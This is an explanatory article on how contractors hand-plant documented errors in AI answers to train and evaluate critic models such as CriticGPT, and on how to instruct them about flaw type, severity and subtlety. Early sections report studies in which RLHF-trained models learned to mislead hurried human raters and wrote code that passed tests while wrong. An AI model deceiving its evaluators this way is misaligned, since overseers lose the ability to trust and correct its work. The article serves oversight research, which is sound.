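# Planting known flaws in AI answers by hand: how contractors insert, document and check errors for training critics

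## Why people are paid to put errors into AI answers

In AI training, tampering means editing an existing answer by hand to insert an error. The editor is usually a contractor, whom a developer pays to edit, review or rate answers, and who then writes down what the error is. The inserted error is called a planted flaw, or a planted bug if it is in program code. Because the error is known, the answer can be used to train and later test a critic, a second AI model that points out what is wrong with another model's work.

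The fullest public account of this work is OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). It describes how contractors put bugs into Python code that ChatGPT had written, and how OpenAI used that code to train a critic named CriticGPT. The company paid people to do this because the usual way of training a chat model has a weakness.

### Training from human feedback

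Chat models get much of their behaviour from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's judgements of their answers to train them. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. Next, people compare two or more answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, and developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Finally, the chat model produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

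The reward model learns from raters' preferences, not from a definition of a good answer. Given a prompt x, an answer y₁ that the rater preferred and an answer y₂ that the rater rejected, training reduces −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where r is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. This quantity shrinks as the preferred answer's score rises relative to the other's. It does not measure whether either answer is true, so if the rater preferred a wrong answer because it read well, training raises that answer's relative score just as it would for a right one.

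Developers don't need a human rater for some tasks, because a computer can check the result. Lambert describes training on these verifiable rewards as the newest part of the toolkit, with RLHF now one stage among several. But many requests to chat models can't be checked automatically, and McAleese and colleagues wanted a method for long, open-ended tasks of that kind. They chose code partly because people can judge it more objectively than conversation.

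Human raters miss errors, and they miss more as the models improve. ChatGPT's mistakes become subtler as it becomes more accurate, which makes its answers harder to compare, according to *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI's plain-language account of CriticGPT. For *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues hired 35 experienced readers and gave them three minutes to judge a model's argued answer to a question about a long passage. They then trained the model against a reward model that imitated human judgements on this task. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, the readers accepted 41.0% of its answers before training and 65.1% after. The training barely improved the model's accuracy. In a parallel experiment on programming, the trained model wrote partly wrong programs that still passed the tests the human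 evaluators thought to try.

These were small models by today's standards, and the raters were in a hurry, so the percentages do not carry over to current systems. The mechanism requires only that raters overlook some errors and that training rewards their approval. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally, with AI-generated research in mind, that training for human approval leaves behind mainly the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch.

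### What a critic is for

A critic takes a question and an answer and writes a critique, a comment that points out problems in the answer. The critique is meant to help a rater notice problems they would otherwise miss. In one example from McAleese and colleagues, a user asks for a Python function that opens files only if they are inside the directory "/safedir". ChatGPT's code works out the file's full path and checks whether it begins with "/safedir". This check also accepts files in a directory named "/safedir2", which is easy to overlook. CriticGPT quoted the line and explained the problem. This was a natural flaw, meaning that nobody had asked ChatGPT to make it.

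Paid raters do miss a good number of serious problems. The same researchers ran CriticGPT over ChatGPT training answers, most of them not code, that a first rater had marked "flawless". Where it reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases they agreed that the answer had a problem that substantially lowered its rating. When a second rater re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, the figure was 6%. The comparison is not quite fair, since the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had already reported a problem.

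Help from a model can also make raters less accurate. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on safety-related tasks. On questions that the AI model got wrong, committees of three unaided raters were correct about 37% of the time. When raters chose from a short list of candidate answers written by the model, committees were correct about 21% of the time. The researchers treat this as an observed difference, not a proven effect of the help, and a list of candidate answers is not a critique. Still, the result suggests that a critic has to be good to be useful, and that someone has to be able to tell whether it is good.

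### The trouble with training one

The obvious way to train a critic is to apply RLHF to its critiques. People compare critiques, a reward model learns their preferences, and the critic trains against the reward model. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) state the assumption behind this kind of scheme, that judging the critic's help is easier than judging the original answer. For example, verifying a bug that somebody has pointed out is easier than finding it.

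A rater can estimate a critic's precision, the share of reported problems that are real, by checking each report. The rater can't estimate its recall, the share of real problems that it reported, on an ordinary answer because nobody knows how many real problems there are. For example, a critic may report two small problems in a program. The critique may be a good one because the program has nothing worse wrong with it, but the rater would fill in the same form if both of them had overlooked a bug that corrupts the user's data.

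A planted flaw supplies part of that missing number. The contractor who inserted the bug can read a critique and judge whether it mentions the bug, even if they could never have found that bug in someone else's code. McAleese and colleagues call this rating critique-bug inclusion (CBI), and their contractors gave it on a scale from 1 (definitely missed) to 7 (definitely included). Contractors agreed with one another more on this rating than on the other questions they answered about a critique. When asked which of two critiques was better, they often disagreed if the code was an ordinary low-rated answer, but agreed noticeably more if it contained a planted bug with a description attached.

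This knowledge is incomplete, though, because a tampered answer may also contain natural flaws that nobody has listed. Planted bugs also differ from the mistakes models make on their own, and the CriticGPT researchers count this difference among the main limitations of their work.

### Four objections to using answers as they are

Planting bugs costs money, and a developer could simply collect critiques of unmodified answers. McAleese and colleagues give four reasons against relying on that.

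Style influences raters' preferences, so a critic can win comparisons by writing critiques that raters like to read, and its developers will then think it is better than it is. Reward models have the same weakness. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested them on pairs of responses built to expose such biases and found that their preferences conflicted with those of the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. Earlier work had found that preference labels correlate with the length of a response. When a bug has been planted, raters can at least judge whether the critique found it, and the answer doesn't depend on style.

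Some claims are too obscure for a rater to validate. In one published sample, CriticGPT flags a short piece of encryption code for importing a library under a name that could collide with an older, insecure library, and for throwing away an authentication tag. The researchers note that at least one of the comments describes a bug that does not exist, but they do not say which. Few readers could tell without looking things up. OpenAI's contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python, and they too sometimes lacked the knowledge of particular libraries that a task required.

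A critique can also leave out a problem that the rater does not notice either. Saunders and colleagues give an idea of how common this may be. Their labelers, contractors whom OpenAI paid by the hour, looked for faults in model-written summaries. They found something to criticise in 54% of the summaries when working alone and in 78% when they had model-written critiques to draw on. Some of the extra criticisms may have been bad, but it is unlikely that all of them were.

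Finally, many answers contain no severe flaw. Comparing critiques of a sound answer can help train a critic not to invent problems, but it does little to train the critic to find serious ones. Tampering makes nearly every answer in the collection faulty. It also keeps the code close to what the model normally writes, unlike code from an existing dataset of bugs.

Planting errors helps with some of these problems more than others. It directly addresses the shortage of faulty answers. It also addresses missed problems, but only for the planted error. It helps much less with obscure claims, because a critique of tampered code can mention the planted bug and then add three more complaints that the contractor cannot judge.

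### From an edit to a trained critic

In the CriticGPT procedure described by McAleese and colleagues, a contractor first edited code written by ChatGPT to introduce subtle bugs. For each bug, the contractor wrote an explanation as if they had caught it while reviewing the code, and checked that an existing critic did not reliably find it. The same contractor then compared four critiques of the tampered code, three from models and one, the gold critique, that OpenAI formed from the contractor's own explanations. The contractor rated each critique on whether it included the planted bug, whether it missed other severe problems, whether it contained nitpicks or hallucinated bugs, and how good it was overall. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the overall rankings, then trained the critic, a model of the GPT-4 family, against that reward model. When the finished critic was used, a search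 procedure generated several candidate critiques and kept one that combined a high reward-model score with enough separate comments. Most of the training data came from tampered answers, and critics trained only on unmodified answers did much worse.

OpenAI has since replaced CriticGPT. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues write in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025) that CriticGPT shaped OpenAI's later methods but suited simpler tasks and was not fit for practical deployment. Its replacement can read a whole code repository and run code, and it checks every proposed code change at OpenAI.

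Researchers were using known flaws before CriticGPT. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues, also at OpenAI, asked labelers to write deliberately misleading summaries that were clearly wrong but slow for a reader to recognise as wrong. The labelers also wrote the "intended" critique of each summary, usually just one. The researchers were testing whether model-written critiques help people find faults, and people shown critiques might report more faults just because they accept bad criticisms. The intended critiques let the researchers check whether labelers who had help found the real fault more often, and they did. The misleading summaries were used to test this assistance, while the critic was trained to imitate human-written critiques of model-written answers, without a reward model.

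### Three jobs that look alike

"Inserting errors" can refer to quite different kinds of work. For CriticGPT, contractors edited answers a model had written and left everything around the bug unchanged. Each tampered answer can therefore be compared with its original, and the critic trained on text much like the text it would later review.

The 2022 labelers wrote wrong answers from scratch, and the error in an answer may not be confined to one place. The same labeler also wrote an honest summary for comparison, but the two were written separately and may differ in every sentence.

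For *BUMP* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2022), workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, edited human-written summaries of news articles. Each worker made the smallest edit that would introduce one error. In a summary about football clubs and their quota of "homegrown" players, for instance, a worker changed "homegrown" to "foreign". The researchers used the resulting 889 pairs of original and edited summaries to test automatic measures of whether a summary is faithful to its source, not to train critics. On a scale where 50% is guesswork and 100% is perfect separation, those measures scored between 50% and 70% at telling the edited summaries from the originals, compared with 70% to 84% on earlier benchmarks. Summarisation models also assigned the edited summaries a lower probability, though the human prose around the error may explain some of that. Errors of this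 kind are hard to detect, but they may not be representative of the mistakes that models make.

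## Choosing the answers and the people who edit them

For CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues took nearly all the answers to be edited from data OpenAI was already collecting to train ChatGPT. This data pairs questions to the assistant with the model's answers. They kept an answer if at least 50% of its lines were Python, then extracted its largest block of code and discarded the rest, including any smaller blocks and ChatGPT's explanation of the code. Because the explanations were removed, contractors couldn't plant a false explanation beside a correct program, although chat models can make that mistake too.

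The code that remains is short. Developers measure length in tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads, and a line of Python takes very roughly ten of them. Unmodified answers in the training set averaged 313 tokens and tampered ones 396. The 95th percentiles were 547 and 660 tokens, so even the long programs would mostly fit on a page or two. Planting a bug does not necessarily add 80 tokens. The questions for the tampered answers are also longer (110 tokens on average, against 92), and tampering does not change the question, so the two groups probably come from somewhat different tasks. Dividing the published totals by these averages gives about 7,300 tampered answers and 5,700 unmodified ones.

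McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that their collection does not represent the work of coding agents, because it has no multi-file projects and no tasks that require a model to navigate a code repository. They also did not investigate bugs spread across many lines, which may be hard to locate or explain. OpenAI's later code reviewer works on whole repositories, and a collection for training that kind of critic would need a different selection rule.

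Real conversations can also contain sensitive personal information. In *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), the news site 404 Media reported from leaked documents that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that some of these chats include such information. A project that gives contractors real conversations has to decide who may see them and what to remove beforehand.

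### When the original is already wrong

Some answers contain flaws before a contractor edits them, and the method that McAleese and colleagues describe has no step for removing these answers. If a contractor plants a bug in a program that already has one, a critique can correctly identify the old bug but miss the new one. Someone who scores the critique against the planted bug will correctly record a miss, but they may also dismiss the old bug as a hallucination because it is not on their list.

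Something similar can happen in medicine. *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024) is a collection of medical texts in which people with medical training planted errors. One text describes a 50-year-old woman with weakness, heartburn and a history of low haemoglobin. The planted error is a test for blood in her stool, when the right next step is an endoscopy. Two doctors reviewed the text without knowing this. One objected that nobody had followed up an earlier cervical biopsy and that she needed an HPV test, and the other found nothing wrong. Both doctors failed when judged against the planted error, though the first one's complaint may have been fair.

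Labeling the untouched originals "good" and using them to count false alarms can also inflate the count. Suppose that 20 out of 200 originals contain a natural flaw. A critic that flags exactly those 20 has made no mistakes, yet its measured false-alarm rate is 10%. MEDEC may have this problem because half of its hospital notes are real notes that nobody edited, and the dataset counts them as correct. Ben Abacha and colleagues cite a survey in which one in five patients who read a clinical note reported a mistake in it. Only the patient could spot many of those mistakes, so the share of notes with a detectable flaw is probably lower than that, but it is unlikely to be zero.

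One remedy is to screen the original answers. This is easiest when the right answer is already known. Part of MEDEC comes from medical exam questions, and its annotators checked each question and its official answer and dropped those that were wrong or ambiguous. Ordinary chatbot answers have no answer key, so someone must be paid to review them. Some flaws will still get through, as they did when OpenAI's raters marked faulty answers "flawless".

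For code, a developer can run tests. If the original passes a test and the tampered version fails it, the edit almost certainly broke something. Passing the test is weaker evidence that the original is sound, since a test covers only the inputs its author thought of.

The easiest remedy is for a developer to claim only that the tampered answer is worse than the original. This is true even if both have other flaws, as long as the edit did harm and did not accidentally repair anything. The claim is enough to train a model to prefer the original and to check whether a critic finds the planted flaw, but not to measure false alarms. A sensible compromise is to make this weaker claim about the whole collection and carefully screen only the originals that will serve as examples of sound work.

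### Who can plant a convincing error

Planting a bug takes less knowledge than finding one, because an editor can choose a bug they understand, while a reviewer has to be ready for anything that might be wrong with the program.

The CriticGPT contractors came from the pool that OpenAI used for training ChatGPT, and they reported their own years of Python experience. When reviewing code, they could run it and consult manuals, but they caught fewer planted bugs than the models did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to short reviews, then to missing domain knowledge, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. Gaps in knowledge probably also affect which bugs people plant. A contractor who has never used a cryptography library is unlikely to plant a subtle misuse of it, so contractors from a general pool will tend to plant general programming mistakes.

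Self-reported skill is a weak basis for hiring. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) reports a test in which people judged whether "they" was singular or plural. Crowdworkers who called themselves experts in English were right 68.5% of the time, and local students 80.8%, but the groups were small and the difference was not statistically significant. A bigger concern is that the researchers had to disregard 23 of the 41 crowdworkers.

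A qualification test lets an employer judge applicants by a sample of their work rather than by their own account of their skills. Only 9 of 27 workers passed the test for BUMP, the dataset of edited news summaries. Tests like this select people who can follow the definitions and produce an acceptable edit when they know someone will check it. They are less useful for predicting whether those people will still be careful on their hundredth edit, or will know anything about the subject of the next answer. An employer who needs subtle flaws in specialised material has to test for that directly, for instance by asking applicants to plant and explain an error in an answer from the field.

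### How medical annotators did it

MEDEC is a useful comparison because its editors needed professional training, although its texts are not AI answers and Ben Abacha and colleagues built it to test error detection, not to train critics. Eight annotators worked on 3,848 texts, of which 2,093 contain one planted error each and the other 1,755 are labeled correct. Each error concerns the diagnosis, the next step in managing the patient, the drug, the treatment or the organism causing the disease.

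Most of the collection, 3,360 texts, comes from medical board exams. Each exam question describes a patient and offers several answers. Four annotators worked the right answer into the description to make a correct text, and one of the wrong answers to make a faulty one. They placed the answer in the middle or at the end of the text, and checked that the automatically rewritten text was still faithful to the exam. In one case a newborn has an injured collarbone, and the right answer is to pin the baby's sleeve to the shirt while the bone heals. The wrong answers include surgery and physical therapy. The exam writers had therefore already done much of the hard work of thinking up plausible errors.

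The other 488 texts are real notes from three University of Washington hospital systems, written between 2009 and 2021. They summarise a patient's condition and give the reasons for treatment. Four medical students planted errors in 244 of them, with no exam to supply the wrong answers. They worked as follows:

1. Software marked medical terms in the note that might be worth changing.
2. The student picked one of these, or another phrase, and labelled it with one of the five error types.
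3. The student replaced it with a similar but distinct concept. They could think of one themselves or take a suggestion from a tool that combined a clinical vocabulary with a language model. The tool did not see the note, and the student made the final choice.
4. The student wrote a justification. The error had to contradict at least two other parts of the note.

Step 4 ensures that a careful reader can find evidence of the error in the note. It also rules out errors that are consistent with the rest of the note, which may be the most dangerous in practice. After editing, software removed identifying details from the notes, two annotators checked each note, and a third settled any disagreements.

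Two doctors then tried to find the errors in a sample of 569 texts from the test set. On the hospital notes, they correctly judged whether a note contained an error 76% and 77% of the time, so medical students had planted errors that qualified doctors did not reliably detect. The doctors differed more when naming the faulty sentence, with one right 71% of the time and the other 42%. The second doctor may have noticed real problems that nobody had planted, or may have believed the planted statement and blamed a passage it contradicted.

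*MedErrBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to turn exam questions into clinical notes in English, Chinese and Arabic, each containing either the right answer or a wrong one. Three language researchers removed invented or unnatural content, and two clinicians reviewed every note. Clinical review found problems in about 12% of the Arabic notes, including outdated procedures and corrections that did not apply. In the English test set, 7.5% of the items had wrong labels, though most of these were less serious confusions between "management" and "treatment". Models can evidently do much of the drafting if specialists check the result and everyone involved knows that a model wrote the drafts.

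### When a contractor quietly uses a chatbot

Contractors can also secretly have a chatbot do the work. This is especially harmful in tampering, because the developer is paying for someone who knows exactly what is wrong with the answer. A contractor who had a chatbot choose the bug and write the description may not understand the bug well enough to judge whether a critique has found it. The collection will also fill up with the kinds of bugs chatbots tend to insert, which a critic built on a similar model may detect unusually easily.

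In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), 404 Media reported that several contractors who train OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026), the agencies involved manage more than 10,000 contractors and audit them for such shortcuts. It is hard to tell from the dismissals how common the practice is, because they include only the people the auditors caught.

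The available rates of chatbot use come from other kinds of online work and vary widely. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same short survey in mid-2025 on Mechanical Turk and on Prolific, a platform geared towards academic research. They suspected 8% of the Prolific group and 84% of the Mechanical Turk group of using a chatbot, based on either an admission or a telltale pattern of copying and pasting. Everyone in both groups had an approval rating above 98% from earlier jobs, so this common hiring filter offered little protection. Each group had only about 50 people, and many of the Mechanical Turk accounts had closely related internet addresses, so they may not have been independent.

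In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 people who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, and 44 had seen responses that they took to be model-written. The figure rose to 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that less experienced researchers miss some cases. Unusually fast work, which 28 of the 44 had treated as a clue, may be an unreliable one, since Xu and Malkin's suspected chatbot users were, if anything, slower than the others.

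Asking people not to use AI is easy and may help a little. Xu and Malkin had 50 Prolific workers promise not to use it, and suspected none of them of doing so. They suspected four of another 50 who had made no promise, but a difference that small could be chance. In a larger and older experiment, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), Prolific workers summarised medical abstracts. A direct request lowered estimated use from 28% to 24%, and adding an obstacle, such as disabling copy and paste, lowered it to 16%. Of the 31 workers whom the strictest checks identified, only 11 admitted to using a chatbot.

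Obstacles also cause problems. When Xu and Malkin disabled copy and paste on Mechanical Turk, they still suspected at least 27.5% of participants, and 29% gave useless answers such as "yes" to an open question. They recommend leaving copy and paste on and recording its use. That advice suits tampering because a contractor may need to move code into another program to run it.

Companies that supply contractors rely on rules and penalties. Handshake AI's *Original Work and Prohibition on Usage of LLMs Policy* forbids contractors to use language models to generate or edit content, or even to correct grammar, without written permission. Contractors must also keep drafts and notes for at least 90 days. The company suspends payment for work it suspects of a violation. If it concludes that there was one, it rejects the work without paying for it and may remove the contractor. The policy includes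 no figures on how well it works. The requirement to keep drafts should be useful for tampering, since someone who planted a bug by hand will usually have notes or failed attempts as evidence. A blanket ban on models would not suit this work, because the CriticGPT contractors had to try their bugs on a model and the medical students could take suggestions from one. The rules therefore have to specify which tools an editor may use and for what.

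## Instructions on what kind of flaw to plant

If the only instruction is "add an error", a contractor could misspell a comment, delete half the program or change a number that the program never uses. Useful instructions specify how many flaws to plant, what type they should be, how much harm they should do, how hard they should be to find and how much of the answer the contractor may change. The most detailed public examples are OpenAI's instructions for its misleading summaries from 2022 and the instructions for BUMP, a collection of edited news summaries. Much less is public about instructions for code.

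### What OpenAI has disclosed about CriticGPT

McAleese and colleagues asked contractors to plant subtle bugs and explain each one. An answer could contain more than one planted bug, and each had to be one that a critic missed at least once in three tries. Contractors then rated every critique separately for each bug. Little else about the instructions is public. OpenAI has not published their wording or any examples that contractors saw. It is also not known whether contractors had to plant particular types of bug, reach a minimum severity or keep their edits short. The researchers printed only the form for comparing critiques, and they did not release the dataset because it came from data used to train the production version of ChatGPT. OpenAI adds in its plain-language account that the work dealt with errors that someone can point out in one place.

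The planted bugs give some clues about the instructions. They were more severe on average than the bugs that raters had caught in ordinary ChatGPT code, and human reviewers had more trouble with them. Some of that extra difficulty was inevitable, because somebody had already found all of the ordinary bugs. CriticGPT also learned to leave out many types of error that were rarer among the planted bugs. If the instructions let contractors neglect a type of error, the critic may learn to neglect it too.

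### Severity and subtlety

Severity is the harm a flaw does if nobody notices it, and subtlety is the effort it takes to find the flaw. A missing bracket that stops a program from running is severe but obvious, while a misspelled word in a comment deep in a long file is subtle but harmless.

Contractors need to plant flaws that are both severe and subtle. If a developer asks only for severe flaws, the quickest way to comply is to break the answer so badly that anyone would notice, and if the developer asks only for subtle ones, it is to plant trivia. Testing each flaw against a critic makes trivia more tempting, because a critic that has learned not to nitpick will not report a harmless flaw, and the contractor will appear to have beaten it. A critic trained to report such flaws would then learn to nitpick again.

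In their 2022 instructions, Saunders and colleagues asked labelers for answers that were "clearly wrong, but take readers a long time to determine as wrong". This means that nobody could reasonably defend the answer after comparing it with the right part of the source, but finding that part takes a long time. Labelers were also told to aim for severe flaws and to vary them. Some were to be accuracy flaws, which contradict something in the source that is hard to find or only implied, and others coverage flaws, which leave out an important detail that is easy to overlook. When OpenAI announced the research, it described the results as summaries with "important yet subtle flaws".

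In one published sample, the question is what happened to a character named Yafa in the winter of 1990. The labeler's honest answer is that Israeli soldiers came to take her father, and the misleading answer is that they came to take her mother. The misleading answer reads just as naturally, so only someone who checks the story can tell it is wrong. The labeler graded the flaw "critical", which is reasonable because the answer contains nothing else of substance. The flaw is not especially subtle, since anyone who finds the right passage will see it. A reader working without a model's help found it and wrote "father, not mother".

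Labelers graded flaws as minor, medium, major or critical, with each grade meant to be about twice as severe as the one before. This scale lets a developer set a minimum severity, such as "major", but people will apply it differently. One reader, working without critiques, called the swapped parent a major flaw and gave the answer 5 out of 7. A second reader, who had model-written critiques, called it critical but, presumably by mistake, gave the answer 7 out of 7, the score for a perfect answer.

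Saunders and colleagues published ten randomly chosen misleading answers, which show roughly how well labelers followed the instructions. The labelers graded four of their own flaws critical, five major and one minor, so they mostly met the request for severity. They did less well on subtlety. Two of the four critical flaws are the reply "No answer" to a question that the text does answer. A third is just the sentence "Earthquakes can't be predicted." The one minor flaw was much better hidden. In a summary about Azerbaijan's interior ministry, the labeler replaced "the police service" with "the judges" in a list of people whose offences the ministry prevents, and the unaided reader missed it. Ten samples are not many, and across the whole experiment unaided readers found only 27% of the intended flaws. Still, severity and subtlety conflict, because readers look hardest at the main point of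 an answer, which is where a flaw does the most damage.

Natural flaws can show contractors what a good compromise looks like. In *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) collected 96 model-written summaries of short stories and looked for errors that are obvious only once pointed out. In one story the narrator asks a woman to be his valentine, she agrees, and he reports that "her heart was mine". He then kills her and carves out her heart to eat it. The summary describes a protagonist who dreams of finding love on Valentine's Day. Three annotators checked the summaries sentence by sentence, and their procedure missed this error.

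The same researchers called a faulty summary "hard" if one of the three annotators missed the error that the other two marked. Of the 20 faulty summaries from the newer models they tested, 15 were hard, compared with 6 of the 15 from older models. All of these models are now out of date, but the trend is a good reason to ask for subtle flaws.

Contractors should avoid planting errors that readers may not agree are errors. In another of the stories, a stray dog believes that its name is Tomorrow because a girl keeps telling it "I'll see you tomorrow". The summary mentions "a small terrier named Tomorrow", which the researchers counted as an error, but many readers would accept it as a fair way to refer to the dog. If a contractor planted this and a critic didn't report it, the developer would learn very little.

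"Subtle" is also a vague instruction. One way to make it more precise is to specify how much of the answer a reader must compare to see the flaw. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) used models to plant errors in scientific papers, and separated surface errors from deeper ones. A reader can catch a surface error, such as a flipped sign, within a single equation, but has to understand a whole paragraph or even the whole paper to catch a circular argument or a misinterpreted experiment. Instructions could similarly require contractors to plant bugs that are visible only to someone who compares two separate parts of a program. A reviewer could check this requirement more easily than whether a bug is "subtle".

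### One flaw or several

Ma and colleagues allowed only one error per summary in BUMP, so only that error could explain a change in a detector's score, and the researchers could compare types of error. The misleading answers of 2022 also usually had a single intended flaw, because the flaw had to be hard to spot and each additional one gives the reader another chance to become suspicious.

Planting several flaws in each answer saves time, since a contractor who has spent half an hour understanding a program can use that knowledge more than once. It may also be more realistic. A critic trained only on answers with one flaw might learn to stop after finding the first.

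Flaws can interfere with one another. If the first bug crashes the program, no test will reach the second, and two errors in a calculation can cancel out. A sensible default is to plant one flaw and add another only if the contractor can demonstrate each flaw with the other fixed.

### A prescribed type or a free choice

Ma and colleagues tried both approaches in BUMP, starting from 200 human-written news summaries. For the first 100, they told workers which type of error to introduce, and this prescribed task produced 693 edits. For the other 100, they let workers choose, and this free task produced 196.

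The researchers defined seven types. A predicate error changes what happened, an entity error changes who or what was involved, and a circumstance error changes the time, duration or place. Each can be intrinsic, if the false detail comes from somewhere in the article, or extrinsic, if it does not appear there. The seventh type is a coreference error, in which a pronoun or similar expression refers to the wrong thing or to nothing. Most of the examples below alter the statement that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the Ebola vaccine in 2019, in an article that also mentions COVID-19 and an outbreak in 2014.

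| Type of error | Example | Prescribed task | Free task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicate, intrinsic | "approved" becomes "produced" | 116 | 17 |
| Predicate, extrinsic | "approved" becomes "rejected" | 76 | 28 |
| Entity, intrinsic | "Ebola" becomes "COVID-19" | 128 | 28 |
| Entity, extrinsic | "Ebola" becomes "SARS" | 115 | 62 |
| Circumstance, intrinsic | "2019" becomes "2014" | 82 | 22 |
| Circumstance, extrinsic | "2019" becomes "2017" | 78 | 33 |
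| Coreference | "it", for a coin, becomes "he" | 98 | 1 |
| Other | | 0 | 5 |
| Total | | 693 | 196 |

Workers had to pass a qualifying test for each task. For the prescribed task, they read an article with seven faulty summaries and had to name the type of error correctly in at least six. For the free task, they judged whether each of four summaries was accurate, and eight people passed by getting all four right. Nobody who had taken the first test could take the second, so the people in the free task had never seen the list of error types. Neither test required applicants to plant an error.

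In 16% of cases, workers introduced a different type of error from the one requested. Some changed a quantity instead of a time or place. For example, one worker changed the value of a drug seizure from $105 million to $250 million. Others were supposed to use a word that was not in the article but picked one that was. These edits still made the summaries wrong, so the researchers could relabel and keep them. In 18 further cases, workers said the requested error was impossible to introduce, but the researchers managed to introduce it every time.

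When workers could choose the error type freely, they rarely needed one that was not on the list, but their edits were much less varied. They introduced only one coreference error and made nearly twice as many extrinsic edits as intrinsic ones, perhaps because it is easier to invent a detail than to find a misleading one in the article.

However, some of the errors they invented were cleverer. In one article, thieves reached a vault through the shaft of an elevator shared by several businesses, which the original summary calls a "communal elevator shaft". A worker on the prescribed task changed this to a "communal staircase", and a worker on the free task changed it to a "private elevator shaft". Both edits count as extrinsic entity errors, but to catch the second, the reader has to realise that an elevator shared by several businesses is not private. Of the 12 automatic measures Ma and colleagues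 tested, nine scored the original higher than the staircase version, but only four scored it higher than the private elevator version. Those tools are long out of date, and the researchers picked the example because it showed a large difference. Still, it illustrates how prescribing an error type can lead people to simply swap one noun for another.

A developer can combine the two approaches by letting contractors choose freely at first, counting what they plant, and then asking for the types they have neglected. For code, these might include misuse of a library, missing checks on input, or errors that appear only when two processes run at once. Someone must still check the labels, since a contractor may label an ordinary logic error a "security bug".

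### How small an edit

BUMP edits had to be minimal and leave the summary fluent, and workers who introduced grammatical mistakes risked disqualification. The error also had to be plausible. The instructions explain that an edit could say that the FDA rejected a vaccine, since rejecting vaccines is part of its job, but not that the FDA ate one.

For the free task, Ma and colleagues also told workers to keep the amount of information about the same, because some workers in a pilot had simply added or removed sentences or phrases. Ma and colleagues discarded those edits.

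Similar rules make sense for AI answers. Tampered code should keep the original's layout and style, and the bug should be one that a programmer or a model might plausibly write. Otherwise a critic could learn to recognise careless editing instead of bugs. OpenAI's 2022 labelers often made edits like these, even though they were asked to write misleading answers rather than edit existing ones. In five of the ten published samples, the misleading answer is the labeler's own honest answer with a word, phrase or sentence changed.

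An edit that is too small can make the flaw too easy to find. Suppose a contractor changes a function to sort from largest to smallest but leaves the comment "smallest first" above it. A reader can then find the bug without understanding the code. Planted errors in hospital notes needed this kind of contradiction as evidence, but a reader can check a program against the user's request, so the contractor can safely update the comment to match the new code.

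A strict limit on the size of the edit also excludes some important mistakes. For example, a program may treat times as local when the user supplied them in another time zone, and this mistake could affect a dozen lines. It would be better to ask contractors for the smallest edit that completes the mistake and keeps the rest of the answer consistent with it.

### Leaving something out

An omission is a flaw in which the contractor deletes something necessary and adds nothing false, so every remaining statement may be true. Omissions need separate instructions because rules written for false statements often exclude them. For example, the free task for BUMP discouraged deletions. In the prescribed task, workers learned that shortening "The Rams won the Super Bowl in Los Angeles last February" to "The Rams won the Super Bowl" was not an error.

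That rule is reasonable for a summary, which has to leave most things out. A deletion is a flaw only if the answer needed the missing part, and the contractor should be able to say why it was needed. The user's question may call for it, safety may require it, or the rest of the answer may be misleading without it.

Two of the misleading summaries from 2022 show the difference. One answers a question about what an article says is forbidden. The labeler deleted a sentence saying that a woman's conversion to Judaism had been revoked because she wore pants and left her hair uncovered. According to the labeler, these violations were central to the article, so a summary of what is forbidden clearly needed them. The other summary covers the responsibilities of the Isle of Man's treasury. The labeler deleted a sentence saying that the division has almost 50 responsibilities, and graded the omission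 "major". Neither of the two readers who reviewed this version complained about the omission. A model's answer to the same question also left out the total, and an unaided reader gave it 7 out of 7. The labeler may have planted a very subtle flaw, but it is at least as likely that most people would not think the summary needed the sentence.

Omissions in code can be both severe and easy to demonstrate. Suppose a contractor takes ChatGPT's "/safedir" function and deletes the step that works out the file's full path. The check that the path begins with "/safedir" is still there and looks sensible. But a user can now request "/safedir/../etc/passwd", which passes the check and leads to a file outside that directory, because the two dots mean "go up one directory".

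Omissions may also be harder for a critic to report. CriticGPT attached each comment to a quotation from the answer, but a missing line can't be quoted, so the contractor has to decide which nearby text the comment should refer to. In some of their data collection, Saunders and colleagues dealt with this by having labelers highlight the missing information in the source, rather than text in the answer as they did for false statements.

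Omissions are worth the trouble of planting, especially when other flaws are too easy to catch. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) found that the first errors he planted in psychology papers were too basic to challenge current models, so he deleted text to create harder ones.

### Good and bad examples

After the first round of BUMP, Ma and colleagues had to clarify their definition of a circumstance error, so they added a list of acceptable and unacceptable edits with a reason for each. Contractors who tamper with AI answers could use the same kind of list, although examples can make people less inventive. Ma and colleagues gave examples to the workers on the free task but warned them not to limit themselves to those types of edit.

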